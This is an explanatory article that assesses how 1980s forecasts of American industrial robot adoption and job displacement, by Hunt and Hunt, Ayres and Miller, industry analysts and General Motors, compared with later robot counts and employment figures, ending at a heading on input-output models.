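# How well past forecasts of industrial robot job displacement held up

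## Industrial robots, job displacement and how a forecast can be scored

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that weld, paint, carry and assemble things in factories. Since the early 1980s, engineers, economists, consultants and government officials have forecast how many jobs these machines would eliminate, and several of their target dates, including 1990, 2000 and 2025, have passed. Most of the forecasts with fixed dates overstated how quickly firms would install robots, and the largest also overstated total job losses. Robots did reduce employment and wages in some places, most clearly in the parts of the United States whose industries adopted the most of them. The forecasts were therefore more wrong about timing and scale than about whether robots displace workers.

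### What counts as an industrial robot

The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics, explains these terms (Müller, 2025). An automatically controlled machine follows a stored program rather than an operator's joystick. A technician can change the motions of a reprogrammable machine without altering its mechanism, and can adapt a multipurpose machine to a different application by physically altering it. A manipulator is a set of segments that turn or slide against one another, and the axes are the directions in which they move.

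This definition leaves out much of what automates a factory. The yearbook's count excludes automated warehouses and equipment that can only load one kind of machine tool or place components on circuit boards. It also excludes software, because a robot must be a physical manipulator. A forecast about "automation" or "computers" therefore covers far more than robots, and robot statistics alone are not enough to score it.

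Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, a study from a US employment research institute, placed robots between skilled workers with general-purpose tools and machinery dedicated to a single product. A robot takes longer to set up than the worker and runs more slowly than the dedicated machinery, but unlike that machinery it can switch tasks. Few firms used this flexibility. Most robots of the time repeated one program on mass-production lines, as a cheaper alternative to dedicated machines.

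According to *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, a Carnegie-Mellon University report by Ayres and Miller (1981), the American inventor George Devol developed the first general-purpose programmable manipulator in 1954 and received a patent for it in 1961. That year, General Motors put a robot called the Unimate to work at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey, where it picked red-hot door handles off a die-casting line and dropped them into cooling liquid. According to a history of the period in The American Interest, workers were glad to lose the task, but most manufacturers declined to follow because labour was plentiful and the machine was expensive and unproven. Ayres and Miller put the number of robots in the United States at 200 in 1970 and 4,000 in 1980.

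Industrial robots first succeeded at spot welding. They were next used to load and unload machine tools, forges and presses, to spray paint, and to stack goods on pallets. Assembly was still at the pilot stage in 1983, because a robot without sight or touch could not tell whether it had fitted a part correctly. Assembly is now an established use, but robots otherwise do broadly the same kinds of work, in much greater numbers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the worldwide operational stock (robots in use) at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, averaged 177 in 2024. According to Müller, electronics firms bought 24 percent of that year's new robots and the car industry 23 percent.

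Even the robot stock is an estimate. For every country except Japan, the federation's statisticians add up the installations of the past twelve years, assuming that each robot leaves service after twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to fifteen, while some low-cost robots now on sale may last less than five. Early figures are even less certain. For the end of 1981, Hunt and Hunt used a trade association's figure of 4,700 American robots, while Ayres and Miller gave nearly 5,500. Given this uncertainty, a forecast of the stock that differs from the published figure by a tenth may still be right.

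### The automation scare of 1958 to 1966

The Unimate arrived during a public scare about automation. US unemployment had risen from about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War, and it was higher at each business cycle peak than at the one before. In 1964 a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson blaming computers and automatic machinery, as The American Interest recounts, and Congress set up a commission that August to investigate. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that weak demand, more than any acceleration in technology, had kept unemployment high. Part of its reasoning was that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, with an allowance for shorter working hours. Output growth had slowed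 from 5.2 percent a year in 1947–53 to 2.4 percent in 1953–60, and an extra 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 the government cut taxes and expanded demand, growth passed 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 while productivity kept rising. This is good evidence about the general level of unemployment in those years, but hardly any evidence about robots, because so few American factories had one.

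### Four quantities that forecasters confuse

The commission distinguished the general level of unemployment from job losses among particular workers, and it counted technology as a major cause of those job losses. The number of American farmers and farmworkers, for example, fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, as farm productivity rose much faster than farm output. Robot forecasts need finer distinctions between technical potential, gross displacement, layoffs and the net effect on employment.

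Technical potential, the share of jobs that robots could do whether or not anyone installs them, tends to produce the largest numbers. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters, 2020), a research review for a task force at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the steps from technical potential to adoption. Engineers must be able to automate every capability that the task requires. Someone must then develop a product that firms can buy, its cost must fall below the wages it would save, and firms must buy it.

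These steps can take decades. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, went on sale in the mid-1950s, and by the early 1960s some analysts thought they seriously threatened machine operators' jobs. Hunt and Hunt report that some 25 years after their introduction, they made up only 3 to 4 percent of American metal-cutting tools. The tools paid off in fewer kinds of work than their promoters had expected, required programming skills that many shops lacked, and were expensive. In a 1978 survey of small machine tool firms that seemed likely customers but had not bought any, over 72 percent had never evaluated the technology.

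Gross displacement is the amount of work robots take over, measured in jobs, before counting new jobs or growth in output. Such a figure can look alarming even when robots aren't the cause. Hunt and Hunt calculated that, if output had stayed fixed, ordinary productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year would have eliminated 4.6 million of the 20.5 million manufacturing jobs of 1978 by 1990, or 22 percent. They used the example to show that assuming fixed output is unrealistic.

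Gross displacement need not cause layoffs, in which people lose jobs they hold. Workers quit, retire and die, and an employer who wants a smaller workforce can often stop replacing them. Hunt and Hunt expected this attrition to absorb most of the displacement, even in the car industry. They expected the harm to fall instead on young and less educated people, who would be unable to get factory jobs. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress added that some workers quit because they see a layoff coming, so low layoff figures can understate the harm.

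The net employment effect is the change in total jobs after counting both losses and gains. Robots lower the cost of production, which can lower prices, raise sales and so raise the demand for labour. Economists call this the productivity effect. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines. Theory does not settle whether these gains outweigh the displacement, and Wolters stresses that the question is empirical.

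### The accounting

Two lines of arithmetic connect these quantities:

**Gross displacement = robots installed × jobs per robot (gross)**

**Net job loss = gross displacement − jobs created by robot production and upkeep, higher output and new tasks**

If the second line is negative, robots have added jobs. Some writers use "jobs per robot" for the gross figure and others for the net one. Hunt and Hunt's forecast for 1990, for instance, works out to two gross jobs per robot.

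An invented example shows why the terms are worth keeping separate. Suppose one region's factories employ 10,000 people, and a forecaster expects them to install 1,000 robots over four years, each doing the work of two people. The forecaster also expects 1,300 new jobs: 100 in installing and maintaining robots, 900 from higher output and 300 in new tasks. Instead, the factories install only 500 robots, each doing the work of three people, and only 600 new jobs appear.

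| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Jobs per robot (gross) | 2 | 3 |
| Gross displacement | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Jobs created | 1,300 | 600 |
| Net job loss | 700 | 900 |

The forecaster predicted twice as many robots as arrived but underestimated the work each would do by a third. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of gross displacement is only a third too high. The actual net loss, however, is larger than forecast. There may still be no layoffs. If 500 workers a year quit or retire, 2,000 leave over the four years, more than enough to cover the 1,500 lost jobs, provided the people leaving held the jobs being cut.

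### Why employment figures cannot score a forecast

Nobody can look up the figures in the right-hand column of that table for a real economy. Official statistics give the approximate number of robots and the number of people at work, but employment changes for many reasons. Suppose a recession and foreign competition remove another 1,200 jobs from the same region, so that employment falls by 2,100. Anyone who compared that fall with the forecast of 2,000 displaced jobs would consider the forecast excellent, even though robots caused less than half of the loss.

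The writer Walter Buckingham made this mistake during the recession of 1961, when he predicted that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never return to making cars, partly because automation had taken their jobs. Hunt and Hunt point out that car industry employment reached new peaks in the mid-1960s and its highest level ever in 1978. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a boom can hide real displacement.

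A fair score therefore compares the forecast with an estimate of what employment would have been without robots (the counterfactual). That estimate should account for what manufacturers would have done instead of buying robots. If they bought robots as a cheaper alternative to dedicated machinery, some would otherwise have bought that machinery and cut the same jobs. Others might have moved production abroad or closed.

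Economists have two main ways of estimating the counterfactual. One, called a shift-share design, compares places. In the United States these are usually commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labour market. The researcher records each zone's mix of industries in an early year, before robots were common, and how many robots each industry later added per thousand workers, either nationally or in other countries. The researcher then multiplies each industry's share of local employment by its robot growth and adds up the results to get the zone's predicted exposure. If the car industry adds 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a zone with 30 percent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 3 robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 2 percent has an exposure of 0.2. Finally, the researcher tests whether employment grew more slowly in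 the more exposed zones, after allowing for other influences such as imports. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used this design to estimate American job losses after 1990.

A plant with a full order book may hire workers and buy robots in the same year, so directly comparing a zone's robot count with its employment would make it look as if the robots had caused the hiring. Predicting the zone's robots from its early industry mix and the industry-wide trend helps avoid this error, because neither depends on one plant's good year.

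The design still has weaknesses. If car makers were losing sales to foreign rivals while they installed robots, zones with many car plants would lose jobs for both reasons, and the researcher has to separate the two. A shift-share estimate also measures only differences between zones. It misses the gain from cheaper cars, which benefit buyers in every zone, and researchers need a further model of trade between zones to turn local differences into a national total. The estimate is net of any jobs that robots create within a zone, so it is not directly comparable with a forecast of gross displacement.

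The other approach compares employment at firms that bought robots with employment at similar firms that did not, before and after the purchase. This examines the decision to automate more directly, but firms that buy robots are often already larger and faster-growing, and they might have added workers anyway. Even better matching cannot correct for what economists call business stealing, in which an adopting firm grows by taking customers from competitors that did not automate. If the firm hires 50 people while its competitors cut 80 jobs, robots appear to raise employment in the comparison, even though the industry has lost 30 jobs.

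## Forecasts of American robots and lost jobs by 1990

American forecasters' estimates for 1990, published between 1980 and 1983, differed by as much as a hundredfold. The policy writer Pat Choate expected at least 10 million factory workers to lose their jobs, partly to robots. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to take between 100,000 and 200,000 jobs. A trade association's count from 1991 gives the approximate number of robots that American firms had by then, and a Commerce Department study gives the number of people who worked for the companies that built them. Checking the job-loss forecasts requires combining the robot count with an assumption about how many jobs each robot replaced.

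### Popular claims

Hunt and Hunt collected the most dramatic forecasts of the period to dispute them. In one, Choate predicted that 10 million to 15 million manufacturing workers, and about as many service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid- to late 1980s. American manufacturing employed 18.8 million people in 1982, so the forecast covered more than half of manufacturing workers. But Choate attributed the losses to both robots and foreign production, and did not estimate how many jobs robots alone would take.

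Others expected robots to create jobs on a similar scale. The forecasters Cetron and O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robotics technicians in the United States by 1990, and Newsweek printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots. The Secretary of Labor told an advisory committee that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists.

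Hunt and Hunt compared these figures with forecasts of robot sales. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots in 1990. With 1.5 million technicians, each robot would have ten people looking after it, and no firm would buy such a machine to save labour. The 800,000 robot makers would outnumber the 717,000 people who worked in the whole American motor vehicle industry in May 1982. Figures available at the time were therefore enough to rule out the largest claims about new jobs.

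### The number of robots

People who sold, bought or analysed robots for a living made more careful forecasts. The Robot Institute of America, the trade association, surveyed its own industry. Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities and Laura Conigliaro of Prudential-Bache analysed the industry for investors. Joseph Engelberger ran Unimation, the leading American robot maker. The University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers ran a Delphi survey, in which organisers question a panel of experts in several rounds to move them towards a consensus. The panel had 36 to 60 members, up to 90 percent of them from companies that used robots.

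The table compares their forecasts with the outcome. Hunt and Hunt calculated some of the stock figures from the forecasters' estimates of annual sales.

| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 | US robot sales in 1990 | Forecast stock as a multiple of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | not given | 1.4–2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | not given | 2.0–2.7 |
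| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 21,575 | 2.6 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 31,350 | 3.3 |
| Michigan Delphi survey | 150,000 | 33,333 | 4.1 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 40,000 | 4.1 |
| **Outcome** | **37,000** | **about 5,000** | |

The stock of 37,000 is the trade association's figure, which the Associated Press reported in *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (Los Angeles Times, September 1991). The sales figure is a yearly rate based on the 1,236 robots that customers ordered in the third quarter of 1990, as reported in the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. Aron, Conigliaro and the Delphi panel expected a 1990 market of roughly $2 billion in 1980 dollars. *Technical reports* (1999), a journal's summary of United Nations robot statistics, put the actual market at $485 million, without adjusting for a decade of inflation.

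Differences in definition explain little of this gap. The trade association adopted its definition of a robot in 1979, before these forecasts, and also supplied the later count. Hunt and Hunt used the same definition, which excluded simple mechanical transfer devices. Comparisons with Japan are harder because the Japanese association also counted hand-operated manipulators and machines that repeat one fixed sequence.

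The American count has weaknesses. It may refer to a date in 1991, when there would have been slightly more robots than at the end of 1990. Imports were hard to track, and if the association did not subtract scrapped machines, fewer robots were at work than it reported. But the association's lowest forecast, 75,000, could have been right only if its later count missed half the robots in the country.

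American firms eventually installed that many robots. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) put the association's estimate at 53,000, so the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range was about four years too early. Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005* gave an estimate of 158,000, so the 150,000 robots that Engelberger and the Delphi panel expected in 1990 arrived about fifteen years late.

In 1985, the forecasts would have looked too cautious. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, put the American stock at 6,250 robots in 1982 and 20,000 in 1985. That is growth of 47 percent a year, faster than any forecaster in the table expected for the decade as a whole. From 1985 to the 1991 count, growth averaged only about 13 percent a year.

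### General Motors' plans

General Motors, the largest buyer of robots, had 302 in 1980 and published plans to have 5,000 in 1985 and 14,000 in 1990, an average increase of 47 percent a year. Most of its robots in 1980 were for welding or painting. The plan for 1990 included 2,700 for welding and 1,500 for painting, but also 4,000 for loading machines and 5,000 for assembly, up from 17 in 1980. Hunt and Hunt noted that GM would install about three-quarters of the assembly robots after 1985. To meet the assembly target, engineers would first have to improve the robots or reorganise the factory floor around them.

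GM at first ran ahead of this schedule. In September 1985 its coordinator of robot purchasing said the company would have about 10,000 robots in its plants or on order by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. By then the company had an estimate of 20,000 for 1990 and had just revised it upward. The whole industry had sold only 5,136 robots in the United States in 1984.

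The trade association's 1991 count has no separate figure for GM, but it can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. According to a government industry review that Tani cites, the car industry and related firms had nearly half of American robots in the mid-1980s. If that share still held in 1990, these companies together had roughly 18,000 robots, fewer than GM in 1985 expected to have on its own. GM could have met its original target of 14,000 only if it owned more than three-quarters of them. That is possible, given how heavily it was buying in the mid-1980s, but the revised target was almost certainly far too high.

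### From growth rates to lost jobs

Hunt and Hunt first asked how quickly earlier technologies had spread. They distinguished product technology, which goes into the goods people buy, from process technology, the equipment that makes those goods. Process technology usually spreads more slowly because each factory has to fit it into existing production. One of their two examples was digital computers, whose number in the United States grew by about 25 percent a year, from 7,600 in 1961 to 491,400 in 1979. The other was numerically controlled machine tools, whose number grew by about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981, and by 12 percent a year in the last ten years of that period.

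The choice of growth rate matters a great deal over eight years, because growth compounds:

**Robots in 1990 = robots in 1982 × (1 + annual growth rate)⁸**

Starting from 6,800 robots at the end of 1982, near Hunt and Hunt's estimate, different rates give these results:

| Annual growth | Basis for the rate | Robots at the end of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Machine tools, 1971–81 | 17,000 |
| 15% | Machine tools, 1965–81 | 21,000 |
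| 25% | Computers, 1961–79 | 41,000 |
| 30% | Bottom of the Hunt and Hunt range | 55,000 |
| 35% | Engelberger's expected rate | 75,000 |
| 40% | Top of the Hunt and Hunt range | 100,000 |

The actual stock of 37,000 implies growth of about 24 percent a year. The computer benchmark would therefore have given a better forecast than Hunt and Hunt or any robot specialist made. Hunt and Hunt used the two comparisons to argue against extravagant expectations, then forecast that robots would spread faster than computers had. The close match is partly luck, since the growth rate averages a boom and a slump, and with only two benchmarks one was likely to be nearer. Still, both benchmarks correctly implied a number below the industry's consensus.

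Hunt and Hunt estimated how many robots the car industry and the rest of manufacturing would each use for welding, painting, assembly, machine loading and other work, and added up the results instead of calculating a total from a growth rate. For the low estimate, they assumed high interest rates and economic growth of about 2 percent a year, and for the high estimate, lower interest rates and growth of 3.5 percent. Because car companies had announced plans for nearly 20,000 robots in total, Hunt and Hunt forecast 15,000 to 25,000 for that industry. They forecast 35,000 to 75,000 for other manufacturers, which had announced much less.

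If about half of the 37,000 robots were in the car industry, as in the mid-1980s, the forecast for that industry was right. Other manufacturers would then have had about 19,000, little more than half the lowest estimate for them. Almost all of the error would have come from industries where robots were still unproven and few companies had published plans.

To estimate how many jobs each robot would eliminate, Hunt and Hunt interviewed manufacturers and users, who generally said that one robot replaced one worker per shift. Robots worked no faster than people. In a study for the Department of Transportation, the engineers William Tanner and William Adolfson similarly put the figure for new installations in the car industry at 0.9 workers, rising to 1.2 by 1990. Running a robot for one shift a day rarely paid, and few American factories ran three shifts, so Hunt and Hunt assumed two shifts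 and a gross loss of two jobs per robot.

They recognised that this could overstate the losses, because some robots would replace older automatic equipment or worn-out robots, and others would be spares. *Technical reports* gives a later United Nations view that one robot generally does the work of at least two people. This suggests that the assumption was reasonable, but the United Nations figure is also a rule of thumb, not a measurement.

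Two jobs for each of 50,000 to 100,000 robots gave 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or 1 percent of manufacturing employment at most. The same calculation for particular occupations gave much higher rates. In the car industry, Hunt and Hunt expected:

- 3,200 to 4,100 welding robots, which would take over 6,400 to 8,200 of the 41,159 welding jobs of 1980, or 15 to 20 percent
- 1,800 to 2,500 painting robots, which would take over 3,600 to 5,000 of the 13,556 painting jobs, or 27 to 37 percent
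- 4,200 to 8,800 assembly robots, which would take over 5 to 10 percent of assembly jobs.

These percentages are inexact. Car industry employment fell by about a fifth between 1979 and 1980, so using 1980 as the base makes the rates higher than they would be with a normal year. The official category of welders also included people at small parts firms that might never use robots, which is one reason the forecast for welders was not closer to 100 percent. Instead of a painter, a painting robot might replace a labourer who moved parts around the paint shop.

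At two jobs per robot, 37,000 robots would have displaced 74,000 jobs gross, about a quarter below the bottom of the range. At three jobs per robot, the total would be 111,000, which is inside the range. Both figures are far below Choate's. For robots alone to have displaced 10 million workers, each of the 37,000 would have had to replace about 270 people.

The forecast rates for car welders and painters are harder to check, because the 1991 count does not divide robots by task. Shipments suggest that these forecasts were at least reasonable. According to figures that Tani reproduces, American manufacturers shipped 1,992 robots for welding and related cutting and soldering in 1984 and 1985, and about 1,070 for painting, gluing and sealing. These totals include exports and sales outside the car industry, but exclude imports. At that pace, the car industry could have reached the forecast numbers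 before 1990. The study's least dramatic forecast, for manufacturing as a whole, was too high, but its alarming forecasts for a few car industry occupations may have been about right.

### Jobs making and servicing robots

Hunt and Hunt expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs by 1990, about one for every three they eliminated. The new jobs would be at robot manufacturers, their direct suppliers, engineering firms that design robot systems, and companies that use robots. More than half would go to engineers and technicians, while most of the eliminated jobs would be semi-skilled or unskilled. Subtracting the new jobs from those eliminated leaves a net loss of 68,000 to 136,000, before counting any gains from cheaper goods and higher sales.

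U.S. Commerce Department data provide a partial check on the forecast. The surviving American robot companies employed 1,440 people in 1985 and 1,345 in 1989. Fewer than a fifth of the 1989 employees, about 250 people, were production workers. Newsweek's estimate of 800,000 people making robots was nearly 600 times the 1989 total. Employment had fallen below the roughly 2,000 that Hunt and Hunt estimated for 1982, even though the country had about five times as many robots.

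Imports explain much of this. Foreign manufacturers supplied at least 62.7 percent of the American market by 1989. GMF Robotics, a joint venture between General Motors and the Japanese company Fanuc, became the largest seller in the United States in 1984, but Fanuc built almost all of its robots in Japan. Most of GMF's roughly 520 employees in 1985 were engineers, salespeople and technicians. A forecaster could have predicted the number of robots correctly and still been wrong about American jobs by assuming that Americans would build them.

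The U.S. Commerce Department also reported that shipments by American manufacturers fell by 33 percent, from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989. But imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million over the same years, so shipments and imports together rose from about $314 million to $332 million. The total includes some exports, but it suggests that the market was stagnant and that American producers lost market share.

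These figures leave out the technicians and engineers at companies that used robots, so they cannot fully test Hunt and Hunt's forecast. At their ratio of about 0.64 new jobs per robot, 37,000 robots would have created roughly 24,000 jobs, which is below their range only because there were fewer robots than they forecast. Cetron and O'Toole's forecast of 1.5 million technicians can be rejected without a count, because it would have meant about 40 technicians for every robot.

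### Why firms bought fewer robots

The growth in robot use in the early 1980s depended heavily on GM. Under its chief executive Roger Smith, the company spent billions of dollars on factory automation to cut labour costs and catch up with foreign competitors, according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. GM's orders made up about 70 percent of GMF's business in 1984. The 10,000 robots that GM expected to have or to have ordered by the end of 1985 equalled half the national stock. Forecasters who extended this trend assumed that GM would keep increasing its purchases or that other industries would take its place.

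GM and its competitors soon cut back. Robot sales flattened in 1986, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reported in November 1987 that some observers expected them to fall by as much as 30 percent that year. It blamed cuts in capital spending by carmakers, who were reportedly finding the new technology difficult. GMF lost $90 million in orders from car companies that said they were short of cash and selling too few cars. In 1985 it had hoped for annual sales of $500 million by 1990, but it reached $223 million.

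Some of the trouble was technical. The U.S. Commerce Department concluded that major customers turned to foreign suppliers because early American robots were often too complicated and buyers had expected unrealistic productivity gains. At GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots smashed cars and damaged one another, according to a University of Texas student project that drew on press reports.

Cost was a more general obstacle, because the robot accounted for less than half of the total. Tanner and Adolfson priced a single robot for tending a machine at $55,000, but the complete installation at $125,000. The rest went on design, grippers, conveyors, controls, safety barriers, training and production lost during startup. For a line of twelve welding robots, the robots cost $850,000 and the whole system $2.5 million.

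The president of GMF's successor company told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that robots cost a third to half as much as they had in 1982. But if other costs stayed the same, halving the price of Tanner and Adolfson's $55,000 robot would have cut the total cost of the installation by only 22 percent, which helps explain why cheaper robots did not produce the expected boom.

Buyers also expected a robot to pay for itself within two or three years, according to the Michigan Delphi panel. That could be hard at the average American wage, which Tani gives as $9.19 an hour in 1984. By a rough calculation, two workers on separate shifts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would earn $36,760, so a $125,000 installation that replaced both would take 3.4 years to pay for itself. In a factory with one shift it would take almost seven. Adding the workers' benefits would shorten these periods, and adding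 the robot's maintenance would lengthen them. Carmakers paid some of the highest wages in manufacturing and ran large plants on several shifts, so the calculation was much more favourable for them than for a small metal shop.

The U.S. Commerce Department gave cheap labour as another reason. It argued that Japan, Sweden and West Germany had adopted robots because they were short of workers, while American manufacturers could hire plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled people for less than a robot cost. International wage figures only partly support this. Tani compared wages with robot density in eight countries in 1984. Outside the United States, countries with higher wages generally had more robots, and wage differences accounted for 81 percent of the variation in density. Including the United States, which had the highest wages but few robots, reduced that figure to 19 percent.

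Tani suggested that the strong dollar had exaggerated American wages, and calculated that the United States would fit the pattern at an exchange rate of 124 yen to the dollar rather than the 1984 rate of about 238. But a strong dollar also made imported robots cheaper for American firms, which should have encouraged them to buy more. The more convincing part of the Commerce Department's explanation is that American employers could easily find workers, whatever they paid them. The department also cited union opposition and older factory machinery that was hard to connect to robots. The union argument is weak, since the car industry, where the United Auto Workers was strong, adopted more robots than any other industry. A union spokesman said in 1991 that the union's own skilled workers often installed the robots.

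Hunt and Hunt had foreseen most of these obstacles. They warned about installation costs, short payback periods, slow starts, the caution of small firms and a shortage of people who understood robots. One company had advertised for an engineer with robotics experience, and only one applicant had any, which was minor. Because they expected these obstacles, Hunt and Hunt forecast fewer robots than the industry did, but even their lowest estimate was too high.

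## Long-range estimates for 2000 and 2025 from Carnegie Mellon and from Leontief and Duchin

Hunt and Hunt based their forecast for 1990 on the number of robots firms were likely to buy. Two other American teams looked further ahead and used different methods. At Carnegie-Mellon University, Ayres and Miller asked companies what share of their jobs robots could do. At New York University, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin modelled the whole economy to calculate how much labour it would need in 1990 and 2000 if firms kept automating. Both teams produced totals in the millions, but neither team forecast how many people would be unemployed.

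The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, described both methods in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984). In what it called the engineering approach, analysts compare machines with people task by task, while in the economic approach they model how industries depend on one another. The office thought both had shortcomings and gave its own forecast mostly in words.

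### The Carnegie-Mellon survey

In April 1981 Ayres and Miller asked the members of the Robot Institute of America, the trade association, what percentage of the jobs in each of 32 occupations a robot could do. Sixteen companies replied. The question covered Level I robots, which were similar to those already on sale, and Level II robots, the next generation, which would have rudimentary senses. Nearly all the robots then on sale repeated a fixed program without sight or touch. According to Hunt and Hunt, Ayres and Miller chose the occupations they thought robots were most likely to take over, and weighted the answers by company size.

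The table gives the answers for three occupations, with job numbers from a later article by Ayres and Miller (1982), *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources*.

| Occupation | Jobs in US manufacturing, 1980 | Level I robots could do: average (range) | Level II robots could do: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 106,178 | 44% (30–100%) | 66% (50–100%) |
| Welders and flame cutters | 400,629 | 27% (10–60%) | 49% (10–90%) |
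| Assemblers | 1,661,150 | 10% (3–20%) | 30% (20–50%) |

The companies' estimates varied widely. One thought robots with sensors could do 10 percent of its welding jobs, and another thought 90 percent. Ayres and Miller put this down to differences in products, the length of production runs and managers' experience with robots. With only 16 replies, a few more could have changed the averages a lot.

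To convert their percentages into numbers of jobs, Ayres and Miller started with metalworking, the group of industries that makes metal goods, machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles. Nearly 3 million people there worked in the nine occupations most suitable for robots. Level I robots could replace nearly half a million of them, and Level II robots about a million. Ayres and Miller then applied the percentages to similar work in the rest of manufacturing. They estimated that Level I robots could eventually replace about 1 million of the country's 8 million operatives (semi-skilled production workers such as machine operators, welders and assemblers), and that Level II robots could replace 3 million, including that first million. They thought the replacement would take at least twenty years.

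Extending the estimate to industries outside metalworking is the weakest step. About 90 percent of robot users were in metalworking, so the survey respondents knew little about robots in food, clothing or furniture factories. Yet 2 million of the 3 million jobs estimated to be replaceable were outside metalworking.

The 1982 article gives larger totals from the same survey because Ayres and Miller added labourers and skilled metalworkers to the operatives, which raised the base from 8 million to 10.4 million people. In this version, Level I robots could replace 1.5 million of them and Level II robots 4 million. The share that Level II robots could replace stayed at about 38 percent, but a reader who saw only the totals might have thought the threat had grown by a million jobs in a year.

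### A larger survey in Japan

In 1984 the Japan Industrial Robot Association put similar questions to a much larger group, with 474 respondents. In *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987) used the answers to estimate what share of Japanese metalworkers robots could replace. The estimates were 63 percent in die casting, 36 percent in painting, 25 percent in pressing and shearing, and 20 percent in heat treatment. They also applied the Japanese percentages to the American workforce, and the results fell roughly between the Level I and Level II estimates from Carnegie-Mellon.

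Painting was an exception. The Japanese answers implied that robots could replace 31 to 33 percent of American metalworking painters, below the 44 percent that the American companies gave even for robots without senses. Painting was one of the best-established uses of robots, so a disagreement of this size suggests that the figures for less familiar work were very uncertain.

Miller had also checked the survey in his doctoral thesis by classifying the metal-cutting tools in American factories. He estimated that Level I robots could operate 9 to 16 percent of them and Level II robots up to 47 percent. The survey had given 14 and 40 percent for operatives. The estimates are encouragingly close, though Miller was one of the survey's designers.

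These comparisons all concern technical potential. The Japanese association also asked about adoption, specifically how much a company would pay to reduce its workforce by one person. The average answer was 1.62 times the price of a robot, but only 0.71 times the price once the cost of the surrounding system was included. On those figures, an installation had to replace about 1.4 workers to be worth buying, so a robot that replaced one worker per shift would have to run two shifts. Ayres and colleagues concluded that Japanese firms could profitably install many more robots than they had.

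### What happened by 2025

In the 1981 report, Ayres and Miller wrote that by 2025 it was "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operative jobs in manufacturing, which then made up about 8 percent of the American workforce. An almost identical sentence in their 1982 article gives the date as "2010 or so". The fifteen-year difference suggests that they meant neither date precisely, and Hunt and Hunt complained that such estimates described what was theoretically possible at no definite time. The statement cannot be strictly wrong, because "conceivable" is not a probability, but it was far off as a description of 2025.

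American factories still employ millions of production workers. Federal occupational counts for the mid-2020s include more than 400,000 welders, well over a million assemblers and more than 100,000 people who paint or coat products. These counts cover all industries, and the job categories have changed, so they are not an exact measure of how much each occupation in the table has shrunk, but they rule out the near-disappearance of these jobs. Ayres and Miller had advised young people to learn skills other than welding and machining, and had criticised a government careers handbook for expecting the need for welders to grow, but someone who took up welding in 1982 could still have made a whole career of it.

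The number of robots supports the same conclusion. At a gross rate of two jobs per robot, replacing 8 million operatives would have taken 4 million robots. The world had 5 million in 2025, but the United States had fewer than half a million. At the same rate, the American robots would have displaced fewer than 1 million jobs, roughly the number that Ayres and Miller thought the robots of 1981 could already replace.

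Progress over Ayres and Miller's initial period of "at least twenty years" was slower still. The trade association's estimate of 158,000 American robots in 2005, 24 years after the survey, works out to 316,000 jobs, about a third of the Level I potential. This does not contradict Ayres and Miller, because they gave only a minimum period.

Many operative jobs disappeared. On a consistent definition, American manufacturing lost roughly 6 million jobs between 1980 and 2025. If robots displaced fewer than 1 million, they could account for at most about a sixth of the loss, or a quarter if each robot displaced three jobs. The rest must have other causes, including imports, other kinds of machinery and changes in what people buy. Occupational counts do not record why a job ended, so they cannot show how many welding jobs, for example, were lost to robots and how many to foreign competition.

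Separating job losses caused by robots from those with other causes is difficult even in principle. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1984 that American carmakers were unlikely to return to their earlier peak employment during the decade, whether or not they adopted robots, because imports had taken part of the market. It added that automation might save some car industry jobs by helping American firms compete, an effect that a count of displaced jobs would miss.

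Ayres and Miller's description of the transition was more accurate than their date. They did not expect a national catastrophe, and pointed out that most operatives of 1981 would have retired or left by 2025, that the jobs would not vanish all at once, and that most new jobs would be outside manufacturing. They also expected office automation to have a more dramatic effect than robots. They were less confident about the period before 2000. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of operatives and labourers were under 45 in 1980, so barely a third would reach retirement by 2000. If robots had spread rapidly, they could have eliminated jobs faster than workers normally left them, but they spread too slowly to test this concern.

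### How an input-output model works

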